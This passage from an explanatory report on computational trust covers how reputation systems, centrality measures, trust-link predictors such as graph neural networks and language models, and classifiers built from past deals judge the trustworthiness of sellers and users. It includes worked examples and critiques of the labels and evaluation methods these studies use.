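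Pre-trusted peers serve three purposes in the algorithm. Their scores are the starting point, which usually makes the calculation converge faster. They also receive the trust of any peer that trusts no one else, because that peer's row in the trust matrix would otherwise be undefined. Finally, through the term $a\,p$, they stop trust from collecting in a closed group. Kamvar and colleagues explain this with a random walker that moves from peer $i$ to peer $j$ with probability $c_{ij}$. A peer's global score is the share of time the walker spends there. The walker would get stuck in a group of malicious peers that trust only each other, except that at each step it jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability $a$.

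The choice of pre-trusted peers is therefore important. Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of them may belong to a group of cheats, suggest picking very few, and leave open how to pick them. Someone must already know that a few members are trustworthy before the network can be used to judge the others.

In the paper's main simulation, 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, shared a network with attackers who worked independently and always supplied fakes. Even when attackers made up 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources by global score. Most of those fakes came from good peers' own mistakes, and 5% of downloads were fake even with no attackers. This is good evidence that links can carry information about conduct, because the simulation defined which peers were cheats independently of the scores. It also assumed that peers can recognize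 a fake file after downloading it, whereas Arden's battery customers could not always make that kind of judgment.

EigenTrust also assumes that a peer that supplies honest files is likely to give honest reports about others, which TRAVOS does not assume. However, Kamvar and colleagues let a peer combine the global score with its own experience, so it can avoid a source that treats it badly but treats everyone else well.

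### Testing centrality against other records

Outside a simulation, researchers do not know who the cheats are, so they have compared centrality with other records that platforms keep. In *Using centrality measures to predict helpfulness-based reputation in trust networks*, De Meo, Musial-Gabrys and colleagues (2017) tested whether users' centrality predicted their reputation for helpfulness, which is based on how helpful other members found their reviews. They computed five centralities (degree, closeness, betweenness, PageRank and eigenvector) for each user in data from Wikipedia and from Ciao and Epinions, two product review sites where users could name the reviewers they trusted.

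Eigenvector centrality was the most important of the five predictors. Centrality is appealing in practice because it is easy to compute once the trust network is known, whereas helpfulness ratings are often too sparse to give reliable scores. But the ranking doesn't show how accurate eigenvector centrality is, and a platform that wants to use it needs to know how many poor reviewers it would let through.

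The study shows only that one kind of reputation predicts another, because helpfulness ratings and trust links both measure the community's opinion. A reader who finds a review useful may rate it as helpful and also add its writer to a trust list, so both may reflect the same judgement. The result is useful for finding reviewers whom the community will like, but it gives little evidence about whether those reviewers took money from a manufacturer.

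Von der Weth and Böhm (2007) complained in *Towards an Objective Assessment of Centrality Measures in Reputation Systems* that nobody had objectively compared the many proposed measures. Their own comparison relied on a reference ranking and a model of how members behave. Real platforms usually have no reference ranking, so researchers have no way to choose between the measures.

This is a serious problem when the measures disagree, as they did on childcare.co.uk, a British site where parents look for babysitters and other carers. *Trust Models Go to the Web* (De Meo, Prifti and Provetti, 2025) collected 80,325 provider profiles and 24,087 reviews from the site. Because most parents had reviewed only one or two carers, the reviews alone formed thousands of disconnected groups. The study connected them by adding the locations where each provider works.

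The providers with the highest betweenness were not among those with the highest PageRank. The betweenness leaders had the most reviews, with 41 and 44 for the top two. Six of the top ten by PageRank had four reviews or fewer, and the top one had three but worked in four locations. Closeness barely distinguished the providers, with the top ten all scoring 0.193 or 0.194. A parent using these measures to find the most trustworthy carer could get a different answer from each, and the PageRank answer would depend heavily on how many postcodes the carer covers.

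The network also didn't help much with strangers, where an agent needs it most. About 91% of the providers had no reviews, and the researchers conclude that centrality offers no information about these providers.

Researchers often combine several centrality measures. *Trusting code in the wild* adds up five to get one rating between 0 and 1, so as not to depend on the bias of any one. Combining measures cancels errors that differ between them. But all five are calculated from the same graph, so if long-standing members have more links for reasons unrelated to their conduct, all five will give them higher scores.

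A central position can be only weakly linked to reputation. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) compares members' betweenness with their reputation on exploit.in, an underground forum where criminals trade crypters (tools that hide malware from antivirus programs), among other things. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the members' rank order, was 0.145, so a member's rank on one measure was a poor guide to their rank on the other. Pearson's correlation, which uses the actual values and can be dominated by a few extreme cases, was 0.501. The study attributes the gap to a handful of members with both very high reputation and very high betweenness; among the other members, the two were only weakly related.

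### What 99% accuracy meant on Konnektid

A more direct way to use centrality is to feed it to a classifier. In 2017, two researchers tried this on Konnektid, a platform where people offer to teach each other skills and then meet in person. They planned to use demographics such as age, the user's knowledge and interests, and the user's centrality as features, but tested only centrality. They built a graph from 37,423 actions logged between September 2012 and August 2015, linking any two users who had interacted in any way. They then computed degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, as well as communicability, which counts the walks of every length that start and end at a user.

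Nobody had recorded whom these users trusted, so the researchers also had to derive the labels from the logs. They defined five metrics, three for trust in the platform and two for trust in other users, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict each one from centrality.

| What the label counts | What the researchers took it to show | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of the user's actions | Trust in the platform | 43%, or 84% with counts grouped in fives |
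| Actions that involve other users | Trust in the platform | 67%, or 92% with counts grouped |
| How often the user was active, with a penalty for not coming back | Trust in the platform | 94% |
| Requests that the user answered with an offer | Trust in other users | 99% |
| Appointments that the user accepted | Trust in other users | 99% |

Most of the difference between 43% and 99% accuracy comes from how hard each prediction task was. In the first row, the classifier had to predict a user's exact number of actions, which took 67 different values among the users. Accuracy nearly doubled when the researchers accepted any answer in the right group of five, even though the centrality measures were no more informative than before.

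The 99% accuracy for appointments largely reflects how rare they were. Accepted appointments made up about 1% of all actions, which the researchers say helps to explain the score. The classifier's recall was only 14%, so it missed 86% of the users who accepted an appointment. If the task is treated as a yes-or-no question, 99% accuracy means that these missed users were at most 1% of all users. The users who accepted an appointment were therefore at most 1/0.86, or about 1.2%, of all users, and a program that always answered "no" would also have scored about 99%. A second classifier, naïve Bayes, had the same accuracy and a recall of 55%. That is a real improvement, though its value depends on how many users it flagged wrongly.

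Centrality had an advantage in predicting the activity labels in any case. The researchers note that a count of all a user's actions corresponds to degree centrality in a graph of all the interactions. Someone who sends many messages to many people gets both many links and a high action count, so the classifier was learning to predict activity from another measure of activity.

The researchers said they wanted to find users more inclined to trust others, whom the platform could recommend to newcomers. Accepting an appointment with a stranger is decent evidence of that inclination, but it is evidence about the trustor, and an agent choosing a teacher needs to know about the trustee. A careful teacher who declines half the requests looks less trusting than a swindler, who has every reason to accept them all. Renaming these labels "trustworthy" would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged,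 but it would then be recommending the wrong people.

The labels are an imprecise measure even of willingness to trust, because a user may decline when they are busy or log in every day out of boredom.

### What a link is worth

The argument for centrality is that repeated purchases are better evidence of trust than reviews. Anyone can write a glowing review, but a buyer who keeps returning to a seller risks money each time and knows something about the seller that an outsider does not. A network combines many such decisions. Eigenvector centrality and related measures also give more weight to the decisions of people whom others rely on, which makes sense if good judges of sellers tend to be good partners. Newcomers also benefit from other people's experience. De Meo, Fotia and colleagues (2018), in *Providing Recommendations in Social Networks*, found that a reputation score computed over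 the whole network was useful only to users with small circles of their own, such as newcomers. This fits the rule in TRAVOS and FIRE that an agent should rely on its own record once it has one.

How far this argument goes depends on the platform. In EigenTrust a link represents a file that somebody downloaded and checked, while on a review site a user can create one with a single click. Livan, Caccioli and Aste (2017), in *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks*, found that users of peer-to-peer platforms rate each other in return far more often than their level of agreement would explain, and that this biases reputation scores. Dowtin and colleagues note that the 2017 study of Ciao, Epinions and Wikipedia found many reciprocated trust links, which they interpret as a sign of underlying friendship. Users could just as well be returning links out of courtesy, in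 which case one link in each pair provides little information about anyone's conduct.

Popularity is the larger worry, because a peer can become more popular without behaving any better than the others. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 good peers and no attackers, in which every peer downloaded from the source with the highest global score. A peer that got slightly ahead received more requests and so more good ratings, which brought still more requests, until it was on its way to supplying nearly every file it could. A different peer came out on top in each run because of early luck, since all were equally honest. To prevent this, the researchers had peers choose sources at random with odds in proportion to their scores, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero. The top peer then supplied 8% of the downloads, where an equal share would have been 5%.

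Marketplaces that list their best-rated sellers first are closer to the version without the cure.

Time has a similar effect. If two equally honest sellers each win one loyal customer a month, the one that opened four years ago has 48 links and the one that opened four months ago has four. In-degree makes the older seller look twelve times better. Some of that gap is justified, since surviving for four years is some evidence of reliability. But a single centrality score mixes how reliable a seller is with how certain we are about it, while TRAVOS keeps the two separate. A centrality score also doesn't fall when an old seller becomes unreliable, unless customers remove their links or the platform gives old links less weight.

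Finally, measures that follow chains of links assume that trust passes along them, which Jøsang's example of the babysitter and the mechanic puts in doubt. The assumption is safest when every link concerns the same task, as in a network used only for file sharing. A score that combines links from buying phone cases, swapping recipes and lending money doesn't measure trustworthiness at any particular task.

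Centrality can still be a useful feature in a classifier trained on real outcomes. The classifier can learn that in-degree adds little once a seller's account age and number of sales are included, or that a high PageRank on a young account is a good sign (or a warning, where cheats buy links from fake accounts). It can learn this only if its labels come from a source other than centrality.

### When feature and label come from the same graph

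In the five-trader example, suppose a researcher has no outcome data and labels a trader "trustworthy" if at least two others trust them. Cleo and Dev get the label. The researcher then trains a classifier on betweenness, and it learns to call any trader with a score of 3 or more trustworthy, which matches the labels for all five traders. Now suppose Cleo has been sending out refurbished batteries for a month and no customer has noticed. The trust links haven't changed, so the labels and betweenness scores are the same, and the classifier still has perfect accuracy while calling Cleo trustworthy.

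The centrality score and the trust label are both calculated from the same links, so the classifier has learned how the two calculations are related, not how anyone behaves. Testing it on held-out users does not reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same formula as the training labels and the pattern holds for them too.

Dowtin and colleagues define trustworthiness as the geometric mean of a person's betweenness and eigenvector centrality, so there is no separate label to check the score against. They tried the measure on networks of 20 nodes with randomly placed links. As they added links, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank, which they took as an indication that truly untrustworthy nodes become rare. However, these nodes had no behavior for the links to reflect. Dowtin and colleagues have also used the measure to weight members' votes on whether to admit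 someone new to a group.

Circularity can be harder to spot when the label seems separate from the network. On childcare.co.uk, reviews are the links in the network, but the number a carer receives also looks like an outcome, since each review means that a family hired the carer. De Meo, Prifti and Provetti point out that this count is built into PageRank, so a match between the two is partly guaranteed. A better test compares centrality in one year with reviews in the next. A model can still score well on this test by predicting popularity rather than trustworthiness, because carers with many clients one year tend to have many the next.

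The same researchers also scored carers without using the graph. They rated each carer's opportunity, ability and willingness, following a theory of trust by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, using evidence from the carer's profile, including the tone of the "about me" text, how happy the face in the photograph looked, and the qualifications listed. The 100 carers with the highest scores had 330 reviews between them, compared with about 23 for 100 carers picked at random. Across all carers, the rank correlation between the score and the number of reviews was 0.238, which is weak but comes from evidence independent of the links.

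The researchers then adjusted the weights to make the scores match the review counts more closely. In the fitted version, a cheerful "about me" text raised a carer's score for ability, and having qualifications lowered it. The samples were small, between 14 and 71 carers in the tabulated runs, so the negative effect of qualifications may be due to chance. It could also arise if qualified carers are full-time childminders who look after the same few children for years and seldom need a new review. The result is not a good reason for a model to rate qualified carers as less able.

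## What do classifiers learn when users have declared whom they trust?

Members of Epinions, one of the review sites where De Meo and colleagues tested centrality, rated one another's reviews and could put other members on a trust list or a block list. These lists record users' own statements about whether they trust a particular person, which activity logs like Konnektid's lack.

The statements on Epinions were fairly narrow judgments of other people's reviews. Members listed people whose reviews they trusted (*Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks*, 2009) and had a block list for reviewers whose work they consistently found inaccurate or poor (*Matrix Factorization with Explicit Trust and Distrust Relationships*, 2014). Epinions used these lists to choose which of a product's many reviews to show each reader.

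A trust-prediction model takes an ordered pair of users and predicts whether the first has listed, or would list, the second as trusted. The order matters because Nora can trust Omar's reviews without Omar trusting hers.

### Inferring trust from other people's trust

The earliest models inferred the missing entries in the lists from the statements members had already made. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, worked with 841,372 statements among 131,829 Epinions members. Of these statements, 85% expressed trust and the rest distrust, and together they covered only about one in 20,000 of the possible pairs of members.

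The method combines four rules. The examples use the network of five traders from the previous section, where Ana trusts Cleo and Dev, Ben and Eve trust only Cleo, Cleo trusts only Dev, and Dev trusts only Ana.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct propagation | Ben trusts Cleo, who trusts Dev, so Ben should trust Dev |
| Co-citation | Ben and Ana both trust Cleo, and Ana also trusts Dev, so Ben should trust Dev |
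| Transpose trust | Ben trusts Cleo, so Cleo should trust Ben |
| Trust coupling | Ana and Ben both trust Cleo, so Dev, who trusts Ana, should trust Ben |

Let $B$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever the user in the row trusts the user in the column. The four rules then become one matrix:

$$C = 0.4\,B + 0.4\,B^TB + 0.1\,B^T + 0.1\,BB^T$$

Multiplying $B$ by $C$ applies one round of inference, and further multiplications extend the chains. At the start, Ben has declared trust only in Cleo. After one round his scores are 1.3 for Cleo, 0.8 for Dev, 0.2 for Ana and 0.1 for Eve. Dev scores well because the first two rules both add to his score.

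Distrust is harder to propagate than trust. If Ben distrusts Cleo and Cleo distrusts Dev, Ben might conclude that Dev is probably fine, since Cleo's values are the opposite of his own. He might equally conclude that Dev is worse than Cleo, since even someone with poor judgement rejects him. Guha and colleagues got their best results with a model in which users ignore all the opinions of anyone they distrust.

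The method was tested by hiding one statement at a time and predicting it from the rest, 3,250 times. The best version was wrong 6.4% of the time. Always answering "trust" would have been wrong only about 15% of the time, so the method was also tested on a balanced set, half trust and half distrust. On that set, the best version was wrong 14.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Without any distrust data its error there was 18.0%, so a few block lists reduced the error by 3.3 percentage points.

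Those errors apply to statements that members had made, and most of the hidden pairs were only two steps apart in the network, so the errors are weak evidence about two members with no acquaintances in common. Propagation also cannot make predictions about a member who has neither made nor received a statement, and it works poorly when links are scarce, as they usually are. Even in a sample of 1,050 Epinions members with at least three reviews each, *Towards Time-Aware Context-Aware Deep Trust Prediction in Online Social Networks* (2020) found trust links for fewer than 1% of the possible pairs.

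### Predicting trust from behaviour

Liu, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting trusts among users of online communities*, used the trust lists only as labels and computed every feature from what users did. They collected 80,348 reviews of videos and DVDs and 1.5 million ratings of those reviews, from 42,503 users. They then found every pair of users in which one had rated the other's review, both had rated the same review, or both had reviewed the same product.

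How often trust accompanied contact depended heavily on the kind of contact.

| Contact between the two users | Pairs | Share with declared trust |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewed the same product | 6,080,855 | 0.08% |
| Both rated the same review | 3,440,569 | 2.5% |
| One rated the other's review | 349,396 | 9.6% |
| One rated the other's review, and both rated the same review | 207,810 | 21.5% |
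| All three | 40,462 | 24.7% |

Suppose we want to know whether Nora trusts Omar. Omar has written ten reviews, and Nora has rated three of them. Review ratings run from 0 ("off topic") to 1 ("most helpful") in steps of 0.2.

| Omar's review | Nora's rating | Days until Nora rated it | Other members' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8, 1.0 |
| Film B | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Film C | 0.4 | 6 | 0.4 |

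The method measures Nora's agreement with other raters of a review by subtracting the average gap between her rating and theirs from 1. For Film B this gives 1 − (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.7. For Films A and C it gives 0.9 and 1.0, so her average agreement is 0.87.

The classifier receives most counts twice, once raw and once scaled to show where they fall between the lowest and highest values in a comparison group. Suppose Nora has rated three of Omar's reviews. She has rated between 1 and 21 reviews by each writer she reads, and Omar's other readers have each rated between 1 and 5 of his. Her count then scales to (3 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 0.1 among the writers she reads, and to (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 among Omar's readers. So she rates Omar's reviews rarely compared with those of some other writers, but fairly often compared with his other readers.

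| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Omar's reviews in total | 10 |
| The same, scaled (the most prolific writer had 412) | 0.02 |
| Omar's reviews that Nora rated | 3 |
| The same, scaled among writers Nora reads | 0.10 |
| The same, scaled among Omar's readers | 0.50 |
| Nora's ratings of Omar at 0.8 or above | 2 |
| Nora's average rating of Omar | 0.73 |
| Nora's average agreement with other raters | 0.87 |
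| Average days until Nora rated | 3 |

The first two rows are user features, which describe one person regardless of who the other is, and the rest are pair features. Other features cover minimums, maximums, medians and standard deviations, and the other two kinds of contact. The full vector has 576 user features and 821 pair features. Its label is 1 if Omar is on Nora's trust list and 0 if he isn't.

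That 0 covers both members Nora had blocked and members she had never thought about. The block lists were private, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart.

Their desktop computer could not handle all ten million pairs, so they kept the 40,462 with all three kinds of contact, of which 9,975 were trust pairs. They put all of a trustor's pairs in the same fifth of the data, trained on four fifths and tested on the remaining one, so the test trustors never appeared in the training data. They tried decision trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes and support vector machines (SVMs). The best were naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence, and an SVM that can draw curved boundaries between the classes.

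| Features | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User only | Naive Bayes | 37.5% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| User only | SVM | 67.9% | 30.2% | 41.8% |
| Pair only | Naive Bayes | 44.0% | 69.5% | 53.9% |
| Pair only | SVM | 70.7% | 36.0% | 47.7% |
| Both | Naive Bayes | 43.4% | 69.7% | 53.5% |
| Both | SVM | 72.0% | 37.3% | 49.1% |

Randomly marking a quarter of the pairs as trust would score 25% on all three measures, so both classifiers did about twice as well as chance. The scores were modest even in 2008. The more lasting result is that pair features predicted trust better than user features, and adding user features to pair features helped little or not at all. When Liu and colleagues ranked all the features by how strongly each was associated with trust, no user feature made the top 50. The top eight all came from one user's ratings of the other's reviews, such as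 the number of high ratings the reader had given the writer.

Some of the link between ratings and trust may exist because trust leads to more ratings. Once Omar is on Nora's list, Epinions shows her more of his reviews, and she will probably rate more of them. The researchers collected ratings and trust lists together, so a count of Nora's ratings may include many that she gave because she already trusted him. A fairer test would use only ratings from before the date of each trust statement.

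In *Predicting Trust from User Ratings*, Korovaiko (2011) argued that 1,397 features were often too many to be practical and that several could naturally be merged into one. He built a smaller set based on reasons members might have for trusting someone, such as giving similar ratings or trusting the same people, and reported gains of 5–20% over earlier approaches.

### How a graph neural network predicts a trust link

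Propagation uses only links and the 2008 classifiers used only behaviour, but a graph neural network can use both. It represents each user as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it updates by mixing in the embeddings of the user's neighbours in the network. Training adjusts the mixing until the embeddings predict links well.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, describe a recent model of this kind. It would predict whether Nora trusts Omar as follows.

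1. It builds a graph in which users and products are nodes. A trust statement links two users and a rating links a user to a product, with dates where the data have them.
2. It gives every node a starting embedding of 64 numbers. These come from paths that run from a user to a product, through the product's category to another product, and on to another user. Two people who review products in the same category therefore start out with similar embeddings.
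3. It takes Nora's most recent neighbours, up to 30 of them on Epinions, and turns each one into a message. The message $m_j = h_j + h_t + h_e$ adds together the neighbour's embedding, an embedding of how long ago the contact took place, and an embedding of the rating or trust level.
4. It scores the importance of each message, taking into account whether the neighbour is a user or a product, and converts the scores $b_j$ into weights:

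$$\beta_j = \frac{e^{b_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{b_{j'}}}$$

If three neighbours score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Applying one more learned transformation to the weighted sum of their messages gives Nora's new embedding. Omar's embedding is computed in the same way.

5. For each product category, a small neural network takes the two users' embeddings and the category's own, and outputs a probability of trust. The model then averages these using learned weights. If the probabilities for three categories are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall probability is 0.61.

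If Omar is on Nora's list, the training penalty for this answer is $-\ln 0.61$, or about 0.49, and the model adjusts its parameters to reduce it. The model has no labels for separate categories, because members either trusted someone in general or did not. The 0.9 for the first category is therefore a by-product of fitting the overall label. Wang, Yan and colleagues illustrate these category scores with examples but could not check them.

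The model did best when it passed information across a single link. Adding longer chains made it slower and less accurate, which is surprising after two decades of work on propagation. The researchers think distant neighbours mostly add noise, and note that the starting embeddings already contain some information from further away. Other models still use longer chains. *TrustGNN* (Huo, Jin and colleagues, 2022), for example, learns a separate pattern for each kind of trust chain and how much weight to give each.

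### The scores in 2025 and 2026

With 80% of the trust links used for training, CAT outscored seven other models on three datasets from review sites. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen trust pair above a randomly chosen non-trust pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is stricter. It is the average of 1 divided by each true link's position when the model ranks it among false links, so a true link in second place scores only 0.5.

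| Dataset | AUC | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Epinions, users seen in training | 0.977 | 0.678 |
| Epinions, users not seen in training | 0.880 | 0.399 |
| Ciao | 0.930 | 0.404 |
| CiaoDVD | 0.988 | 0.841 |

On Epinions, the MRR fell by about two fifths for users not seen in training (the cold-start problem), but it was still well above the next best model's 0.293.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared trained graph networks with general-purpose language models in *LLM4Trust*. They gave each language model three solved examples and a written description of a small part of the network around two users, then asked it for the level of trust. MoleTrust is an older propagation method. Advogato was a site where software developers vouched for each other's skills, and PGP is a network of people who certify one another's encryption keys. The scores are F1 pooled over all trust levels, which here equals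 accuracy.

| Method | Labelled examples | Epinions | Advogato | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoleTrust | No training | 0.691 | 0.584 | 0.640 |
| Best graph network | Three | 0.783 | 0.518 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Three | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.850 |
| TrustGNN | 80% of the data | 0.881 | 0.744 | 0.872 |

On Epinions, DeepSeek-V3 performed as well as a network trained on 569,206 labels. Graph networks depend heavily on such labels, and *KGTrust* (2023) found that their performance dropped sharply when they had fewer trust links. The language models in this comparison date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The tested models took several seconds per pair, whereas a trained graph network can process thousands of pairs in less than a second.

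Oddly, though, very different methods scored almost the same on Epinions: TrustGNN, two other trained graph networks, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 0.879 and 0.881. The language models used at most ten links as input. Perhaps about 88% of the pairs are easy to classify and the rest are nearly unpredictable from the network. Knowing how the researchers chose the non-trust pairs would help explain this.

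### The easy "no"

Review sites show who trusts whom, but seldom who distrusts whom. Liu, Zhang and Yan (2018), in *Predict Pairwise Trust Based on Machine Learning in Online Social Networks*, found only one official public dataset that included distrust. Wang, Yan and colleagues therefore used negative sampling, as most researchers do. They randomly picked as many unlinked pairs of users as there were trust pairs and treated them as the "distrusted" set.

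The Epinions data in *LLM4Trust* probably have the same origin. Exactly half of the 711,508 links, or 355,754, are trust links. That count matches the 356,000 links in an Epinions dataset with no distrust that *Simultaneous Inference of User Representations and Trust* (2017) used, so somebody seems to have added the other half.

Two random members of a large site have almost certainly never had contact. In the 2008 data, only 0.6% of all possible pairs had any of the three kinds of contact. Suppose a test has 1,000 trust pairs, 900 of which have had some contact, and uses 1,000 random pairs as non-trust examples, six of which have. A rule that answers "trust" whenever there has been any contact gets 1,894 of the 2,000 right, or 95%, without using any information about what happened during that contact. If the 1,000 non-trust pairs had all been in contact too, the same rule would be right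 45% of the time.

Liu, Lim and colleagues took on the harder task in 2008. Each of their non-trust pairs had all three kinds of contact, so the classifier had to tell a writer whom Nora reads and trusts from one whom she reads but doesn't trust. The models have certainly improved since then, but their F1 of 54% can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.977 from seventeen years later, because both the measure and the question differ.

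Random negatives also penalize good predictions. Nora might well trust Omar if she came across him. If the sampling labels them a "distrusted" pair, a model that predicts she would trust him is scored as wrong, even though it was built to find such matches.

Results on data with real distrust are much weaker. Bitcoin-OTC and Bitcoin-Alpha were trading platforms where anonymous users rated one another, and about 90% and 94% of the ratings, respectively, expressed trust. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained models on the earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of trust cases and the share of distrust cases that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The best models reached 0.676 on Bitcoin-OTC and 0.607 on Bitcoin-Alpha. This test is also harder because distrust is rare and the models have to predict later ratings, so using real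 distrust may not explain the whole difference. But a shopper's agent choosing between two sellers is in a situation much more like the Bitcoin traders' than like a random draw from Epinions.

### Whom people trust, and who deserves it

Even with better negative examples, the label would still record one person's opinion of another. If a film distributor secretly started paying Omar for favourable reviews, Nora would keep him on her list of trusted users and the label would still be 1.

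Epinions members also had reasons other than reliability for listing people. Korovaiko mentions similar tastes and friendship, and suggests that links between friends may need separate treatment because the friends may have little else in common. Reviewers also had a financial reason to want to be listed, since Epinions paid royalties according to how often people read their reviews.

The 2008 result about pair features supports the same conclusion. Omar's reviews are the same whoever reads them, so if the labels mostly recorded how reliable those reviews were, his general record should have predicted the labels about as well as Nora's own ratings of him did. It predicted them clearly less well, though still better than chance, so the lists seem to contain some information about a writer's general quality and a good deal about the reader.

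One defence of relying on declared trust is that a recommender needs nothing more. Epinions wanted to show Nora reviews she would find useful, and her own trust list is very good evidence of which ones those are. Some data support this. *Leveraging Social Signal to Improve Item Recommendation for Matrix Factorization* (2018) found that 73.4% of members with more than five trust links had tastes closer to those of the people they trusted than to those of random users. Trust lists also record more than shared taste. *Dynamic matrix factorization with social influence* (2016) compared a network of trust links with a network of members who gave similar ratings and found few links in common, so a recommender with access to both has more information.

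This defence is convincing for choosing which film reviews to show somebody. A mistake wastes one of Nora's evenings, and if she keeps liking Omar's reviews, then in one sense there was no mistake. The defence is much weaker for the agent buying a laptop battery, which would learn to make the same mistakes as the shoppers Arden has fooled.

Even a review site has some interest in whether the reviewers its users trust are trustworthy, because its readers presumably want products they like. It could check whether readers who take up a suggested reviewer are happier with what they buy afterwards, but it would then be using outcomes as its labels and would hardly need the trust lists.

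## Can an agent judge strangers from its own past dealings?

A shopper's agent that has bought once from each of thirty sellers can use the outcomes of those purchases as labels. These labels have an advantage over trust lists, because a dead battery counts as a failure however much the shopper liked the seller. The agent has never bought from the seller it is now considering, but some of the thirty probably share features with that seller, and the agent can learn which features matter.

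Liu, Tredan and Datta (2011), in *A generic trust framework for large-scale open systems using machine learning*, compare judging a stranger to picking a restaurant abroad. Bob knows nobody who has eaten there, so he compares its menu, prices, location and number of customers with those of restaurants where he has eaten well or badly.

### Turning past deals into a classifier

The framework predicts whether a particular deal will succeed, rather than rating the seller overall. For each past deal, the agent records features it could have known beforehand. These describe the seller (such as their country), the seller's account (such as its age and number of sales) and the goods (such as the price). The agent labels the deal 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. To assess a new offer, it trains a classifier on its own past deals of the same kind, using only battery purchases if the offer is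 for a battery, and then runs the classifier on the offer.

Liu, Tredan and Datta tried two standard classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per deal. It chooses the weights $v$ that maximize

$$J(v)=\frac{v^T S_b\,v}{v^T S_w\,v}$$

$S_b$ measures how far apart the average successful deal and the average failed deal are, and $S_w$ measures how much deals vary within each group. The agent expects a new deal to succeed if its score is closer to the average score of past successes than to that of past failures.

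Suppose the agent has bought eight batteries. The four good ones cost $90 or $110 and came from sellers with 600 or 800 past sales, in every combination. The four bad ones cost $60 or $80 and came from sellers with 100 or 300 past sales, again in every combination. If we measure price in tens of dollars and sales in hundreds, the good batteries average (10, 7) and the bad ones average (7, 2). Price and sales vary equally within each group, so the best weights are the gaps between the averages, 3 for price and 5 for sales. With these weights, the average good battery scores 3 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 65, and the average bad one scores 31.

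A new seller, Cedar, asks $70 and has 600 sales. Its score is 21 + 30 = 51, which is 14 from the average success and 20 from the average failure, so the agent expects a good battery. The framework calculates the confidence in this prediction as the difference between the two distances divided by their sum, which is 6/34, or 0.18. Birch, the honest newcomer, asks $100 but has only ten sales. It scores 30.5, almost exactly the average failure, and the agent rejects it with a confidence of 0.97. That confidence measures how closely Birch resembles past failures, not the chance that the verdict is right.

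The other classifier, a decision tree, splits the past deals at each step on the one feature with the highest information gain, meaning the one that best separates successes from failures. Here, a split at $85 and a split at 450 sales both separate the eight deals perfectly, so the choice is arbitrary. A tree that splits on price rejects Cedar, while one that splits on sales accepts it. The tree's confidence is 1 in both cases, because confidence depends only on how well the features separated past deals. When the classifiers disagree, the framework follows the more confident one, so an arbitrary split would override LDA's cautious answer.

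An agent with few past deals can use what other agents have learned from theirs. They send it their LDA weights and group averages, not their opinions of a particular seller, and it relies more on agents whose earlier contributions led to correct predictions. Because these agents don't know which seller it is considering, they would find it hard to praise or smear that seller.

### The auction test

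Liu, Tredan and Datta tested the framework on data from Allegro, an auction site, with 10,000 sellers, 10,000 buyers and more than 200,000 transactions. They counted a transaction as successful only if its feedback was positive. The classifiers used three features of past transactions in the same product category: the price, the number of items the seller had already sold, and the share of the seller's feedback that was not positive. The researchers ranked the buyers by experience and had each of the most experienced judge 100 random transactions, half of them successful.

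Errors rose as the researchers added less experienced buyers. For buyers with more than six past deals, LDA was wrong on fewer than 10% of the test deals and the decision tree on fewer than 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Borrowed knowledge helped inexperienced buyers most when it came from 60 others. LDA then wrongly approved 8% of the test deals and wrongly rejected 4.2%. With knowledge from more than 60 others, errors rose again, which the researchers attribute to differences in taste, such as whether a day's delay counts as a failure.

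These results look less useful on the real site, where only about 0.9% of transactions had explicitly negative feedback. The error rates appear to be shares of all test deals, which would mean LDA missed 16% of the failures and rejected 8.4% of the successes. In 10,000 deals on the site, about 90 would fail. LDA would catch 76 of them but also reject about 830 good deals, so only one rejected deal in twelve would have gone wrong. A buyer with many other sellers to choose from may accept that, but honest sellers would lose business.

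The test is also weak evidence about complete strangers, because two of the three features come from the seller's record on the site, which a seller with no sales does not have. The experiment did not measure how well price and category work alone. The researchers counted sales as of the time of each deal but did not specify whether they did the same for the share of non-positive feedback. If that share included the deal being judged, it partly revealed the outcome it was meant to predict.

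The labels are also buyers' feedback, so an agent whose owner never noticed Arden's refurbished batteries will learn that sellers like Arden are safe.

### StereoTrust

A classifier's weights can be hard to explain to a shopper. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) fully describes StereoTrust, a four-step model that uses explicit groups instead.

1. The agent sorts its past partners into groups by their features, keeping the features with the highest information gain. Groups can overlap.
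2. It adds up its good and bad dealings with all the members of each group and calculates a beta estimate for the group, as it would for a single seller.
3. It finds the groups to which the stranger belongs.
4. It averages the estimates of those groups, weighting each by its share of the agent's dealings.

Suppose the agent has never dealt with Birch but knows that Birch is a battery specialist with an account less than six months old.

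| Group | Good | Bad | Beta estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery specialists | 10 | 2 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Accounts under six months old | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

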